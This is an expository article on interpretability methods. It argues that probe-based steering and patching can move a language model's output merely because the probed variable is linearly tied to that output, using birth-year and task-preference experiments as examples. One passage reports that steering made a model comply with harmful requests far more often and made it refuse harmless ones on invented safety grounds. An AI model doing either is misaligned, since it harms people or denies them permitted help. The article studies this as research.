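# Spurious effects in interpretability interventions when the probed variable is linearly tied to the output

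## Probes, interventions and three different causal claims

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In one standard experiment, a researcher finds a direction in the network's internal numbers that predicts some quantity, such as the birth year of the person a question is about. The researcher then pushes those numbers along the direction while the network runs, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, researchers often conclude that the network uses the quantity to answer.

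Pushing a network's activations along a probe's direction can change the answer without showing that the network uses the probed quantity. If the quantity is a linear function of the answer, the direction that predicts it may only be a direction that moves the answer. The same push would then have the same result in a network that never computed the quantity. The effect is spurious in the narrow sense that the answer does change, but the researcher attributes the change to the wrong variable.

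### Activations, the residual stream and logits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then revises the vector at each position, drawing on earlier positions. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) call the vector at one layer and one token position an activation. Each activation has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B, a language model used in several of the experiments on birth years. Here, h denotes an activation.

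Each layer computes something from h and adds the result to h rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far the residual stream. Each layer's input and output pass through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the network's matrices to match without changing its behaviour. No single entry of h therefore has a special status, and researchers look instead for directions in the space, each of which may involve thousands of entries. A researcher who adds a vector to the residual stream is performing the same operation that every layer performs.

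After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax exponentiates them and rescales them into probabilities. If u_A is the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token A, the logit of A is the dot product u_A·h (multiply matching entries, then add up). Researchers often compare two candidate answers by their logit difference:

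y = u_A·h − u_B·h = (u_A − u_B)·h

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate activation patching with a prompt in which John and Mary visit a shop, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name the recipient. They measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which they prefer to probabilities because it is mostly linear in the residual stream. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

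The formula also shows that the output has its own direction. At the last layer, this direction is u_A − u_B, apart from a normalisation step that recentres and rescales the vector. At earlier layers, later layers process h before the network produces its answer, so the output direction is the gradient of y with respect to h, the direction in which a small change to h raises y fastest. The output y can be a logit difference or any other number that measures the network's behaviour, such as the year it gives in reply to a question.

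### Finding a direction for a variable

Call the quantity that the researcher wants to find in the activations the probed variable, z. A linear probe is a linear map that predicts z from h:

ẑ = w·h + b

Here ẑ is the prediction, b is a constant, and the weight vector w gives the probe direction. To fit the probe, the researcher collects activations h_1, h_2 and so on for many inputs with known values z_1, z_2 and so on. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the w and b that minimise the total squared error:

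Σ (w·h_j + b − z_j)²

Ridge regression minimises the same sum plus a penalty on large weights:

Σ (w·h_j + b − z_j)² + λ‖w‖²

The researcher sets the strength of the ridge penalty, λ. When λ is zero, ridge is the same as OLS. The penalty matters most along directions in which the activations hardly vary, because OLS can assign a very large weight there based on a tiny correlation, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows.

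The difference of class means requires no regression. The researcher sorts the inputs into two groups, averages the activations in each, and subtracts:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

The difference of means requires two groups, which are obvious for a concept such as positive sentiment. For a birth year, the researcher could split the people at 1950. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that the difference of means ignores how widely the activations spread within each group, which a discriminant probe corrects for. They build a continuous family of directions from such a probe to the difference of means, controlled by a penalty like the one in ridge regression. As the ridge penalty λ grows, the ridge direction also turns towards the covariance between h and z, which points along the difference of means when z takes only two values. OLS, ridge and the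 difference of means are therefore closely related, but they can give very different directions on the same activations.

None of the three procedures runs the rest of the network. Each uses only the activations and values of z that the researcher supplies, so the later layers don't affect its result.

### Steering, patching and distributed alignment search

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual objection to probes, which is that a network may not use a property even if a probe can predict it from the network's activations. Researchers usually respond by changing the activations and observing the effect.

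Steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector while the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. The remaining layers then run on h′ instead of h. If v is the probe's weight vector w, the push always changes the probe's reading, since w·(h + αw) = w·h + α‖w‖². Whether it also changes y depends on the later layers.

Activation patching takes the new value from another input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the saved one. The logits for "Paris" and "Rome" show how far the answer has moved. The input that supplies the activation is the source and the one that receives it is the base. Copying the entire activation at a site is whole-state patching, and it needs no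 learned direction:

h′ = h_source

A researcher with a direction v, scaled to length 1, can copy only the component along v:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

If the base is a person born in the 1920s and the source a person born in the 1980s, the patch replaces the base activation's component along v with the source's and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. The new component comes from a real run of the network, which steering does not guarantee. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) warn in *Causal Abstraction* that steering can push a hidden vector to values that no input would produce, and can even change a vector that is constant across all inputs. Patching a constant vector would change nothing, because its value would be the same in the source and the base.

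Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction from the results of the patch itself. Atticus Geiger and co-workers introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher states what the output should become if the patch carried over the source's value of z, and a training procedure adjusts v until the network's actual output comes as close as possible. For a single direction and a numerical output, DAS minimises, over all v of length 1,

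Σ (y(h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v) − y_target)²

where y(·) is the output the network gives after the patch and y_target is the output the researcher's hypothesis predicts. When Emneby and colleagues applied DAS to birth years, the target was the decade in which the source person was born. The general method learns a rotation of the whole activation space and swaps several coordinates at once.

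How informative a successful intervention is depends on the training objective. A probe is fitted to z, so finding that it also affects the output is new information. DAS searches for an effect on the output, so Emneby and colleagues remark that finding one afterwards is about as surprising as finding that a probe can predict the variable it was trained to predict.

### A variable tied to the answer

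Suppose a researcher asks a language model what year Karl Popper was born and probes its activations for the year it is about to state. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) used this setup with Llama 2, fitting a regression from the model's activations to the birth years it gave for many people. The probed variable was therefore the same number as the output.

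More generally, a linear tie is a relation

z = a·y + b

that holds across the data, exactly or with some noise. When z is the stated year and y is the stated year, a is 1 and b is 0. If the question asks instead how old the person turned in 2000, and the probe still targets the birth year that goes with the answer, the tie is z = 2000 − y. The variable and the output now have different names and different units, but either one fixes the other. If the researcher fits the probe to people's true birth years, as Emneby and colleagues did, the tie has noise in it, and the noise is as large as the model's mistakes.

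When birth year and the answer are exactly linearly tied, even a perfect record of activations and birth years is not enough to determine whether a direction represents the person's birth year or the model's upcoming answer. Later birth years always go with higher answers (or lower ones, if a is negative), so more data of the same kind does not help.

### What a changed output may support

Suppose the researcher now pushes the activation along v and the stated year gets later. Three claims are on offer.

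1. The effect claim: moving the activation along v changes the output.
2. The encoding claim: the position of the activation along v carries the value of z.
3. The use claim: the network uses z to compute the output. Later layers take the internal value of z as an input and respond to it as the meaning of z requires.

The experiment establishes the effect claim directly, at least for the inputs and intervention strengths that the researcher tried. The encoding claim rests on how well a probe predicts the variable, and accurate prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an effect on the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in vision transformers, which process images, on a counting task. Probes recovered the count accurately from the final-layer activations at the objects' positions, yet patching those activations no longer affected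 the model's prediction. In the middle layers, patching activations at the objects' positions flipped predictions, although probes found little information about the count there.

The use claim requires more than prediction and effect together. Einstein's birth year bears on how old he was in 1950 and whether he was born before Popper, as well as on the digits in a reply about when he was born. If later layers use an internal birth year as a birth year, editing it should also affect the model's answers to questions like these. Heinzerling and Inui list the comparison of Einstein and Popper among their open questions, along with what exactly their directions encode.

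Even when an intervention scores perfectly, it can be unclear which variable it acts on. In one experiment in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, DAS found a part of a network's activations that behaved exactly like a variable for lexical entailment, the relation by which "puppy" implies "dog". Although the interventions worked, further analysis showed that this part broke down into representations of which words were present, so describing it as an entailment variable had overstated what it represented.

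The dispute in this literature is about the step from the effect claim to the use claim, which researchers readily take. Lincroft and colleagues write that interventional techniques change an activation and measure the output, "showing what the model uses". *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, notes that probes often find features with no causal relevance. It argues that concluding that a model uses a direction to represent a concept requires proof that the direction affects the output, and it uses steering to provide that proof. This requirement is reasonable, since a direction with no effect on anything plays no part in the answer, but it does not follow that an effect is enough to establish use.

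*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes controlling a behaviour from showing that the model represents it. Steering that reliably shifts a model towards politeness identifies a control handle. Claiming that the model represents politeness means claiming that an internal variable for politeness mediates between input and output. This requires further evidence, for example that the same vector works on other kinds of input and fits with the model's other computations. Geiger and colleagues likewise distinguish knowing how to control a network from knowing how it reasons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet the bird recovers its song if the region is permanently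 destroyed. The sudden silencing disturbed downstream circuits, so its immediate effect was real but a poor guide to what the region did.

Canby and colleagues argue that an intervention can show that a network uses a property if the edit is complete, meaning that it fully changes the representation of that property, and selective, meaning that it leaves other properties unchanged. Selectivity is harder to achieve when the property is linearly tied to the output, because the edit may also change the representation of the output directly. Suppose one network's early layers compute a birth year, which later layers convert into digits for a question about the year and into an age or a comparison for other questions. A second network's early layers only raise the scores of some digits over others. Pushing activations along a direction fitted to the stated years can make both networks answer with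 a later year, but only the first network uses a birth year.

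## The case that a successful intervention shows the variable is used

Interventions became popular as a way to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds in it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the information and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. If BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, relies on part-of-speech information, its predictions should get worse when that information is removed.

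The procedure trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the directions it relies on from every activation, and trains a new classifier on what is left, repeating this until a new classifier does barely better than guessing the most common label. With all the words visible in the input, BERT predicted 94.1% of them correctly before any deletion and 61.9% after the directions for coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) were deleted. Deleting the directions that mark the start of a phrase did not lower BERT's accuracy, although a probe could identify phrase starts with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing.

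Elazar and colleagues ran two controls on these results. In the first, they deleted as many random directions as they had removed for coarse parts of speech. This left accuracy at 89.7%, so most of the original damage came from the particular directions removed. In the second, they gave the true labels back to the damaged network and retrained its final step, and accuracy recovered to 97.3%. The random-direction control gave weaker support to the result for dependency labels, which describe each word's grammatical role. Removing these labels took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and cut accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions cut it to 12.3%.

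Later researchers often set a property to a new value instead of deleting it. Canby and colleagues call both methods causal probing and write setting a new value as do(Z = z′). For example, in a sentence about a boy with some keys who locks a door, the researcher edits BERT's activation so that it encodes a plural subject. If BERT uses the subject's grammatical number, it should now favour "lock" over "locks". Canby and colleagues checked both kinds of edit with separately trained probes and found that setting a new value was more reliable than deletion at every layer.

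### The mediation argument

Setting a value allows a more demanding test than deleting it, because a theory of the computation predicts a specific new output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some internal location and then adds z. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation at that location, and pastes it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The unedited runs output 15 and 6, so an edit that had no effect, or that only carried over the first run's answer, would not produce 12.

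They call this form of activation patching an interchange intervention. If the network's output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, they conclude that the location encodes x + y and that the network uses that value as the first step of the sum.

The general form of the argument comes from mediation analysis, which asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Let y(x) be the output on input x, and let Z(x) be the state of some internal component on that input. Switching the input from x to x′ has a total effect:

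y(x′) − y(x)

The researcher can also keep the input x and give only the component its value from x′. The change in output is then the indirect effect through Z:

y(x, Z ← Z(x′)) − y(x)

When the two are equal, the component completely mediates the effect of the input. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, shows that complete mediation is a special case of its framework, in which the high-level explanation is a chain from input to mediator to output.

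If a network computes its answer from a probed variable z, then changing the internal value of z to z′, and nothing else, should produce the answer for z′. When a researcher makes this edit for many inputs and many values and gets the predicted answers, the researcher concludes that z mediates the output and therefore that the network uses it.

The last step assumes that there is little more to being a cause than this. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) takes having a particular causal structure to mean satisfying counterfactual statements about interventions. Someone who accepts this view will find it odd to grant that every intervention came out as predicted and still ask whether the network uses the variable. In practice, researchers test a sample of the counterfactuals, and Geiger and colleagues score the result by the proportion of interventions on which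 the network and the theory agree.

The argument therefore needs edits that are complete and selective, the two conditions that Canby and colleagues set. In the addition example, the researcher replaces everything at the location specified in the hypothesis. With a learned direction, the researcher infers that the edit sets z from the fact that the direction predicts z.

### Moving a stated birth year

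Heinzerling and Inui carried out the best-known experiment of this kind on a numerical variable. They took six properties from the database Wikidata: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they sampled 1,000 well-known people or places, asked Llama 2 a question about each, such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?", and recorded the number it gave. They also saved the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the network.

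Heinzerling and Inui found directions with partial least squares regression, which looks for the few directions in which the activations vary most strongly together with a target. In the 5,120-dimensional activations of Llama 2 13B, seven directions were enough to predict the stated birth years with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. R² was at least 0.79 for the other properties, except elevation, where it was 0.43. When they shuffled the numbers among the people, or replaced the activations with random vectors, the regression found nothing predictive. These controls tested the prediction but not the intervention that followed.

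For the intervention, they pushed activations along one direction at a time, in 80 steps that covered the range of positions seen in the data. They applied the push across five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the name, partly because later layers can repair a narrower edit. The edited answers for Karl Popper, born in 1902, show what happened along the first and fifth of the birth-year directions:

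| Strength of push | Stated year, direction 1 | Stated year, direction 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| +0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| +0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| +1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

The answers move in the right direction, though with plateaus and a jump to 1619. Heinzerling and Inui measured how consistently the answers rose using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when every stronger push gives a higher answer. For birth year, the average was 0.84 across 100 people whom they had not used to find the directions. The correlation was 0.88 for elevation but only 0.55 for longitude. Population answers jumped wildly. With a strong enough push, the answer for the German town of Zittau rose from 40,000 inhabitants to 7.5 billion.

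They then tested each direction on questions about the other properties, including three new ones. In Llama 2 7B the average correlation was 0.65 for the property a direction was meant for and 0.53 for the others. For the 13B model they report 0.85 and 0.58, although the nine values for matching properties in their published matrix average only 0.74. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed the stated start of a person's career as consistently as it changed the stated birth year, with a correlation of 0.84 for both. Some of this is expected, since a person born later should also start work later. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some of it may come from directions for small and large numbers in general, which the network turns into years or metres depending on the question.

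They describe the interventions as "establishing a causal relationship between monotonic representations and LM behavior". A follow-up, *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025), goes further and argues that models use the encoded numbers to make comparisons. Its evidence comes from applying the same regression to comparison questions, such as whether one footballer was born before another, and intervening in the resulting subspaces.

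### Steering a choice between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to preferences. They looked for an internal quantity that encodes how favourably a model evaluates a task and helps determine which task it picks. They mainly studied Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, which they asked to choose between two tasks and complete the one it chose. The tasks included competition mathematics, ordinary chat requests and harmful requests.

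From many such choices they fitted a utility for each task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the project's first report, on an online forum, gives the formula. A task A has a score μ_A, and the model picks it over task B with probability

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.84. A ridge probe then learned to predict a task's score from the activations on a prompt that contained only that task. On new tasks its predictions correlated with the fitted scores at about 0.87 at the layer that Gilg and colleagues later steered.

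To steer a choice, Gilg and colleagues added the probe direction to the activations at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. With pushes of 5% of the typical activation length at layer 23, the probability of choosing a task differed by 0.94 between the positive and the negative push. At 6%, the choice followed the steering nearly every time. Steering only one of the two tasks gave a difference of about 0.5. They chose the 6% limit after seeing the results on their 150 evaluation pairs, so they describe the range as exploratory.

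The forum report had been much more cautious. It called the causal effect "weak" and found a shift of about 17% in choice probability on 300 pairs where the model did not already clearly favour one option. That experiment used a probe from layer 31, whereas the later layer-by-layer sweep found that steering worked best between layers 17 and 26. This probably explains a good part of the difference.

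The result did not carry over to a larger model. On Qwen-3.5-122B the probe predicted the scores even better, with a correlation of 0.946, but the largest swing at the 5% setting was 0.06. Much stronger pushes did not reproduce the effect either. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks.

### Both targets come from the output

In neither study did the researchers fit the probe to something they had measured independently of the model's behaviour. For Heinzerling and Inui, the target was the stated year itself. Gilg and colleagues fitted theirs to scores derived from choices, and rearranging their formula shows how close the two are:

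μ_A = Φ⁻¹(P(A over B)) + μ_B

For a fixed alternative B, the score z of task A is a linear function of the output y if y is measured as Φ⁻¹ of the probability of choosing A over B. Apart from errors in fitting the scores, this is the linear tie z = a·y + b with a = 1 and b = μ_B. Unlike in the birth-year study, the activations come from prompts in which the model faces no choice.

The addition example had no such tie, because the third number varies and x + y alone does not determine the answer, and a successful edit there gives an answer that neither original run gave. When the probed variable is the stated year, the theory predicts that an edit to 1957 will make the model answer 1957, but an edit that acted directly on the answer would be expected to have the same effect.

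### Replies from the defenders

One reply is that the output changes with the size and direction of the push. In the birth-year results, pushing an activation further in one direction gives later years, and pushing it the other way gives earlier ones. In the preference results, the choice moves towards a task or away from it according to the sign of the push. Damage to the network alone is unlikely to explain either pattern.

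A second reply is that a random direction does not have the same effect. The forum report repeated its steering experiment with a random direction of the same length, and the choice probability shifted by an average of −0.8%, indistinguishable from zero. Something specific to the probe direction therefore moves the choice, but neither this control nor the graded response identifies what it is.

Defenders can rely more on evidence that the effect transfers to new contexts. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a series of personas, including an evil one whose preferences run against those of the default assistant. A probe trained without any persona predicted these personas' choices better than the assistant's own preferences did, and steering along the probe's direction controlled the choices of every persona they tried. They could make the evil persona pick helpful tasks, which is hard to explain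 if the direction only strengthens obedience to the persona prompt. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the model like or dislike a topic. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task matching that topic had the largest change in probe score among 50 tasks.

Steering also had effects outside the two-way choice. When the model rated its willingness to do a task on a scale of 1 to 10, its answers rose from 0 to 12 as steering went from negative to positive. Positive steering raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and negative steering made the model refuse harmless requests on invented safety grounds. A direction that only raised the score of the label "Task A" would not have these effects. The direction may still affect something broader than preference, such as a general readiness to do whatever the steered text asks, although at the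 positive extreme the model also turned down some tasks as beneath it.

A commenter on the forum report raised a related worry that the probe might detect which text is likely to appear in the answer. The author replied that the probe is applied to each task separately, so it cannot compare two options. This answers the worry that the probe detects a choice the model has already made, but it doesn't show what the direction does when a researcher adds it to one of two tasks in a prompt that asks for a choice.

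Gilg and colleagues report what they call tentative evidence that the network first evaluates each task and then stores a choice at the end of the user's message. They ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the marker that closes the message from one run into the other. Copying it at a single layer between 28 and 34 reversed the model's choice more than half the time, but copying it before layer 25 or from layer 35 on almost never did. Steering on the task tokens worked best in earlier layers, which fits this order of events.

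Their deletion experiment suggests the opposite. When they removed the preference direction from every token at a given layer, the model's choices matched the original ones 98 to 99% of the time, even at layer 23, where steering was strongest. Removing a random direction lowered agreement further, to between 75 and 96%. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule for amnesic probing, a deletion that does no more harm than a random one is no evidence that the network uses the property. Gilg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the choice also depends on many other directions, so removing this one has little effect. They also acknowledge that one direction out of 5,376 may be too little to remove, and that testing this would require deleting a larger subspace.

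## The case that a linear tie is enough to produce the effect

Most of the evidence that a network uses a probed variable can also appear in a network that never computes it, as a short calculation shows. The calculation assumes only that the variable is linearly tied to the output and that the output depends linearly on the activation.

### Where the probe direction comes from

Suppose the activations h at some layer have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of entries varies together. They also vary at least a little in every direction, so Σ has an inverse. The later layers turn h into the output by a single dot product:

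y = u·h

Here u is the output direction. The researcher studies a variable z with a linear tie to the output:

z = a·y + b + ε

The last term, ε, is noise that is uncorrelated with h. With unlimited data, OLS picks the w that solves Σw = cov(h, z), where cov(h, z) lists the covariance of each entry of h with z. The constant b and the noise add nothing to these covariances, so

cov(h, z) = a·cov(h, u·h) = aΣu

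w = Σ⁻¹(aΣu) = au

The probe direction is therefore the output direction multiplied by a. Steering along it with strength α changes the output by

u·(h + αw) − u·h = αa‖u‖²

The probe points in the direction to which the later layers are most sensitive, even though it was fitted without them, because the values of z already contained the output.

Other fitting methods find other directions, and these also move the output. The covariance direction is aΣu, and a push along it changes y by αa(u·Σu). Since u·Σu is the variance of y, the change is nonzero whenever the output varies. The ridge direction is a(Σ + λI)⁻¹Σu, where I is the identity matrix. For any penalty λ, a positive push along it raises y if a is positive and lowers y if a is negative. Partial least squares, which Heinzerling and Inui used for birth years, takes the covariance direction as its first direction.

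For the difference of means, the result holds whatever the distribution of the activations:

u·(μ₁ − μ₀) = (average y in group 1) − (average y in group 0)

If a researcher sorts people into early and late births, and the model gives later years for the second group, adding the difference between the groups' mean activations makes any answer later by exactly the gap between the groups' average answers.

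Sadeghi and Becker give the corresponding relation for two groups. Their discriminant probe is the best direction for reading the variable, and multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the difference of means, up to a scale factor. The groups differ along this second direction, which is distinct from the probe and related to it as Σu is to u above.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a similar result for all the logits at once. In their simplified language model, each context has its own vector, and a fixed matrix turns that vector into logits. They steer with the difference of means between a group of contexts that express a concept and a group that do not. If ℓ is the list of logits for some context, and ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average logits in the two groups, the steered logits are

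ℓ + α(ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)

Everything on this line is an output of the unsteered model. The researcher's reason for sorting the contexts into two groups affects the result only through the groups' logits before steering.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries, h₁ with variance 4 and h₂ with variance 1. The output is y = h₁, and the probed variable is z = 0.5·h₁, so a is 0.5. The probe direction is w = (0.5, 0). Adding (2, 0) to the activation raises the probe's reading by 1 and the output by 2.

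A researcher who thinks the network computes y from z would write y = 2z and predict that raising z by 1 raises y by 2. The prediction is exactly right, although this network only passes h₁ to the output. In general, the probe's reading equals a·y plus a constant, so any edit that raises the reading by 1 raises y by 1/a, whatever the edit's direction.

Now add noise with variance 1 to z. The probe direction stays at (0.5, 0), and raising its reading by 1 still moves y by 2. The slope from an ordinary regression of y on z falls, however:

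cov(y, z) / var(z) = 2 / 2 = 1

The intervention now has twice the effect expected from the correlation, because the probe's reading leaves out the noise in z. A researcher could mistake this for a sign that the edit had isolated a cause that was hard to see in noisy data.

The network may also store information about z that it never uses. Let z = 0.5·h₁ + h₂, and let the output y still be h₁. A probe with w = (0.5, 1) predicts z perfectly. The smallest edit that raises the probe's prediction by 1 is w/‖w‖² = (0.4, 0.8), which raises y by 0.4. Adding (0, 1) would raise the prediction by the same amount without changing y, because the later layers ignore h₂.

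The covariance direction here is (2, 1), so the edit along it that raises the reading by 1 is (1, 0.5). This edit raises y by 1, which is also the slope of y on z in the data. When the activations determine z completely, an edit along the covariance direction always reproduces this slope, so the intervention provides no evidence beyond the correlation.

| Probed variable | Change in y, probe direction | Change in y, covariance direction | Slope of y on z in the data |
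|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0.5·h₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| z = 0.5·h₁ + noise | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| z = 0.5·h₁ + h₂ | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

(Each edit raises the probe's reading by 1.)

A researcher who had predicted a change of 2 would take a change of 0.4 as a warning. But researchers seldom make such precise predictions in steering experiments. They usually set the strength of the push as a fraction of the typical activation length and check whether the output moves the right way, which it does in every row of the table.

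A network that does use z can compute the same function of h as one that doesn't. Its later layers could first compute z = a(u·h) + b and then y = (z − b)/a, which simplifies to y = u·h. Every edit to h at this layer therefore has the same effect on y in both networks. To tell them apart, the researcher has to measure something other than y or examine the steps between h and y.

### Ties that are not linear

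The confound does not require the tie to be a straight line. Stein's lemma, a result in probability theory, covers the case where h has a Gaussian distribution. For a smooth function g, it states that

cov(h, g(h)) = Σ·E[∇g(h)]

where ∇g(h) is the gradient of g and E denotes the average over inputs. If z = f(y) and y = u·h, the gradient of z with respect to h is f′(y)·u. The OLS probe is then

w = Σ⁻¹Σ·E[f′(y)]·u = E[f′(y)]·u

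The probe still points along the output direction, and only its length depends on the shape of f. For z = y³ and an output with mean zero and variance 4, the average of 3y² is 12, so w = 12u. The probe explains 60% of the variance in z, but steering along it moves the output as reliably as it would if the tie were linear.

For z = y² with y centred on zero, the average of 2y is zero, so w is zero and the probe finds nothing. If y instead has mean m, then w = 2m·u. The probe would therefore still find the square of birth years that average around 1900, because over a couple of centuries the square of a year is almost a linear function of the year. A variable such as the distance from the average year would behave like y² with m = 0, so the probe would miss it, which makes a null result hard to interpret.

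Statisticians knew of this behaviour well before interpretability research. Balabdaoui, Durot and Jankowski (2016), in *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model*, trace the estimator to David Brillinger's 1983 work. They list two typical conditions under which least squares recovers u, up to scale, from a nonlinear function of u·h. First, the average of h given y must be a linear function of y, as it is for Gaussian and other elliptically symmetric distributions. Second, the nonlinear function must be correlated with y, as any non-constant monotone function is.

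*On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models* (2017) calls the Gaussian assumption crucial to this result. Real activations may not be Gaussian, so under a nonlinear tie a probe may also pick up directions unrelated to the output. An exact linear tie doesn't require this assumption, because w = au for any distribution with an invertible covariance matrix.

A curved tie gives the researcher one extra clue. If a network really computed y as the cube root of z, raising z from 0 to 1 would move y by 1, and raising it from 8 to 9 by only 0.08. Steering along the linear probe instead moves y by the same amount from either starting point.

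### What changes in a deep network

In a real transformer, y = F(h) for some complicated function F, and the output direction, ∇F(h), differs from input to input. If the activations are Gaussian and z = a·F(h) + b, Stein's lemma gives

w = a·E[∇F(h)]

The probe finds the direction of the output's average gradient. A small push along this direction changes the output by about αa‖E[∇F(h)]‖² on average across inputs. This average change has the expected sign, although the output can move the other way on single inputs whose gradient points away from the average.

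For large pushes, the gradient no longer predicts the change in output well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the added vector persists in the residual stream up to the output, where it adds to any changes the later layers make in response. As the push grows without limit, the final normalisation shrinks the prompt's contribution towards zero, and the logits approach those of the steering vector alone. In the birth-year experiment, a linear model cannot produce the plateaus in the answers for Karl Popper or the jump to 1619.

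The derivation also assumes unlimited data. With fewer examples, the oversized weights that Emneby and colleagues found in OLS probes can turn the fitted direction far from u. It also assumes that the researcher fits the probe and steers on the same kind of input, which was not the case in the preference experiments. The calculation applies there only if the output direction in the choice prompts resembles the direction that the probe found in the single-task prompts.

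Some evidence from real models is consistent with the output direction producing the effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to see which token scores highest. For each of 24 pairs of answer classes, Billa measured how often the logit lens already ranked the correct answer first, and how far steering could raise the probability of a target answer. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by up to 0.77, but the change was typically below 0.01 for concepts related to whether a number is odd or even.

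Billa also passed the steering vectors through the unembedding. Across three models, the score this gave the target token had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect, so vectors that pointed more towards the target's logit direction tended to have more effect. Information in other forms was not enough for steering to work. In Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe could recover the next item of sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" with 91% accuracy at layer 5, but steering at layer 13, halfway through the network, had no effect.

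These experiments have a built-in tie because Billa sorted the prompts by their correct answer before taking the difference of means. Part of the agreement across layers comes from depth, since both the logit lens and steering work better in later layers. When Billa controlled for depth, the correlation fell to 0.51. Someone who believes the network uses the variable can add that a network might well store a variable it uses in a form close to the output. Still, the results make it hard to treat successful steering as evidence of more than closeness to the output.

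### How far a correlation predicts an effect

A direction that correlates with the output does not necessarily have a large effect on it. Guo, Li and Chen (October 2026) compared correlations and effects for features from sparse autoencoders in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, each with its own direction d.

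For each feature, Guo and colleagues regressed the output on the feature's score, d·h, at the last token. The output was the standardised log-probability of the answer, so the probed variable and the output were the same quantity. The slope of this regression predicts how much the output should change per unit of push along d. The actual effect of a small push is the average of d·∇F(h), which Guo and colleagues call the attribution. They prove that the difference between prediction and effect splits exactly into three terms:

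predicted change − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual is the slope fitted across inputs minus the average gradient. If h is −1 or 1 with equal probability and y = h³, the line through the two points has slope 1, but the gradient at both points is 3, so the residual is −2. The residual is zero when the output is a linear function of the activations or when the activations are Gaussian.

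The omitted-variable term arises when a probe reads one part of the activation and other parts vary with it. Suppose the two entries of h are always equal, and y depends only on the second. A probe on the first entry predicts that raising it by 1 will change y by 1, but editing that entry alone leaves y unchanged.

The edit-gradient covariance appears only when the size of the edit differs between inputs, as it does in deletion. Let h be 0 or 2 with equal probability, and let y = h²/4. If h is set to zero, the probe predicts an average change in y of −0.5, whereas the attribution is −1. The two differ because the larger value of h gets both the larger edit and the steeper gradient, which the probe's prediction does not account for. Steering adds the same vector to every input, so the covariance is zero.

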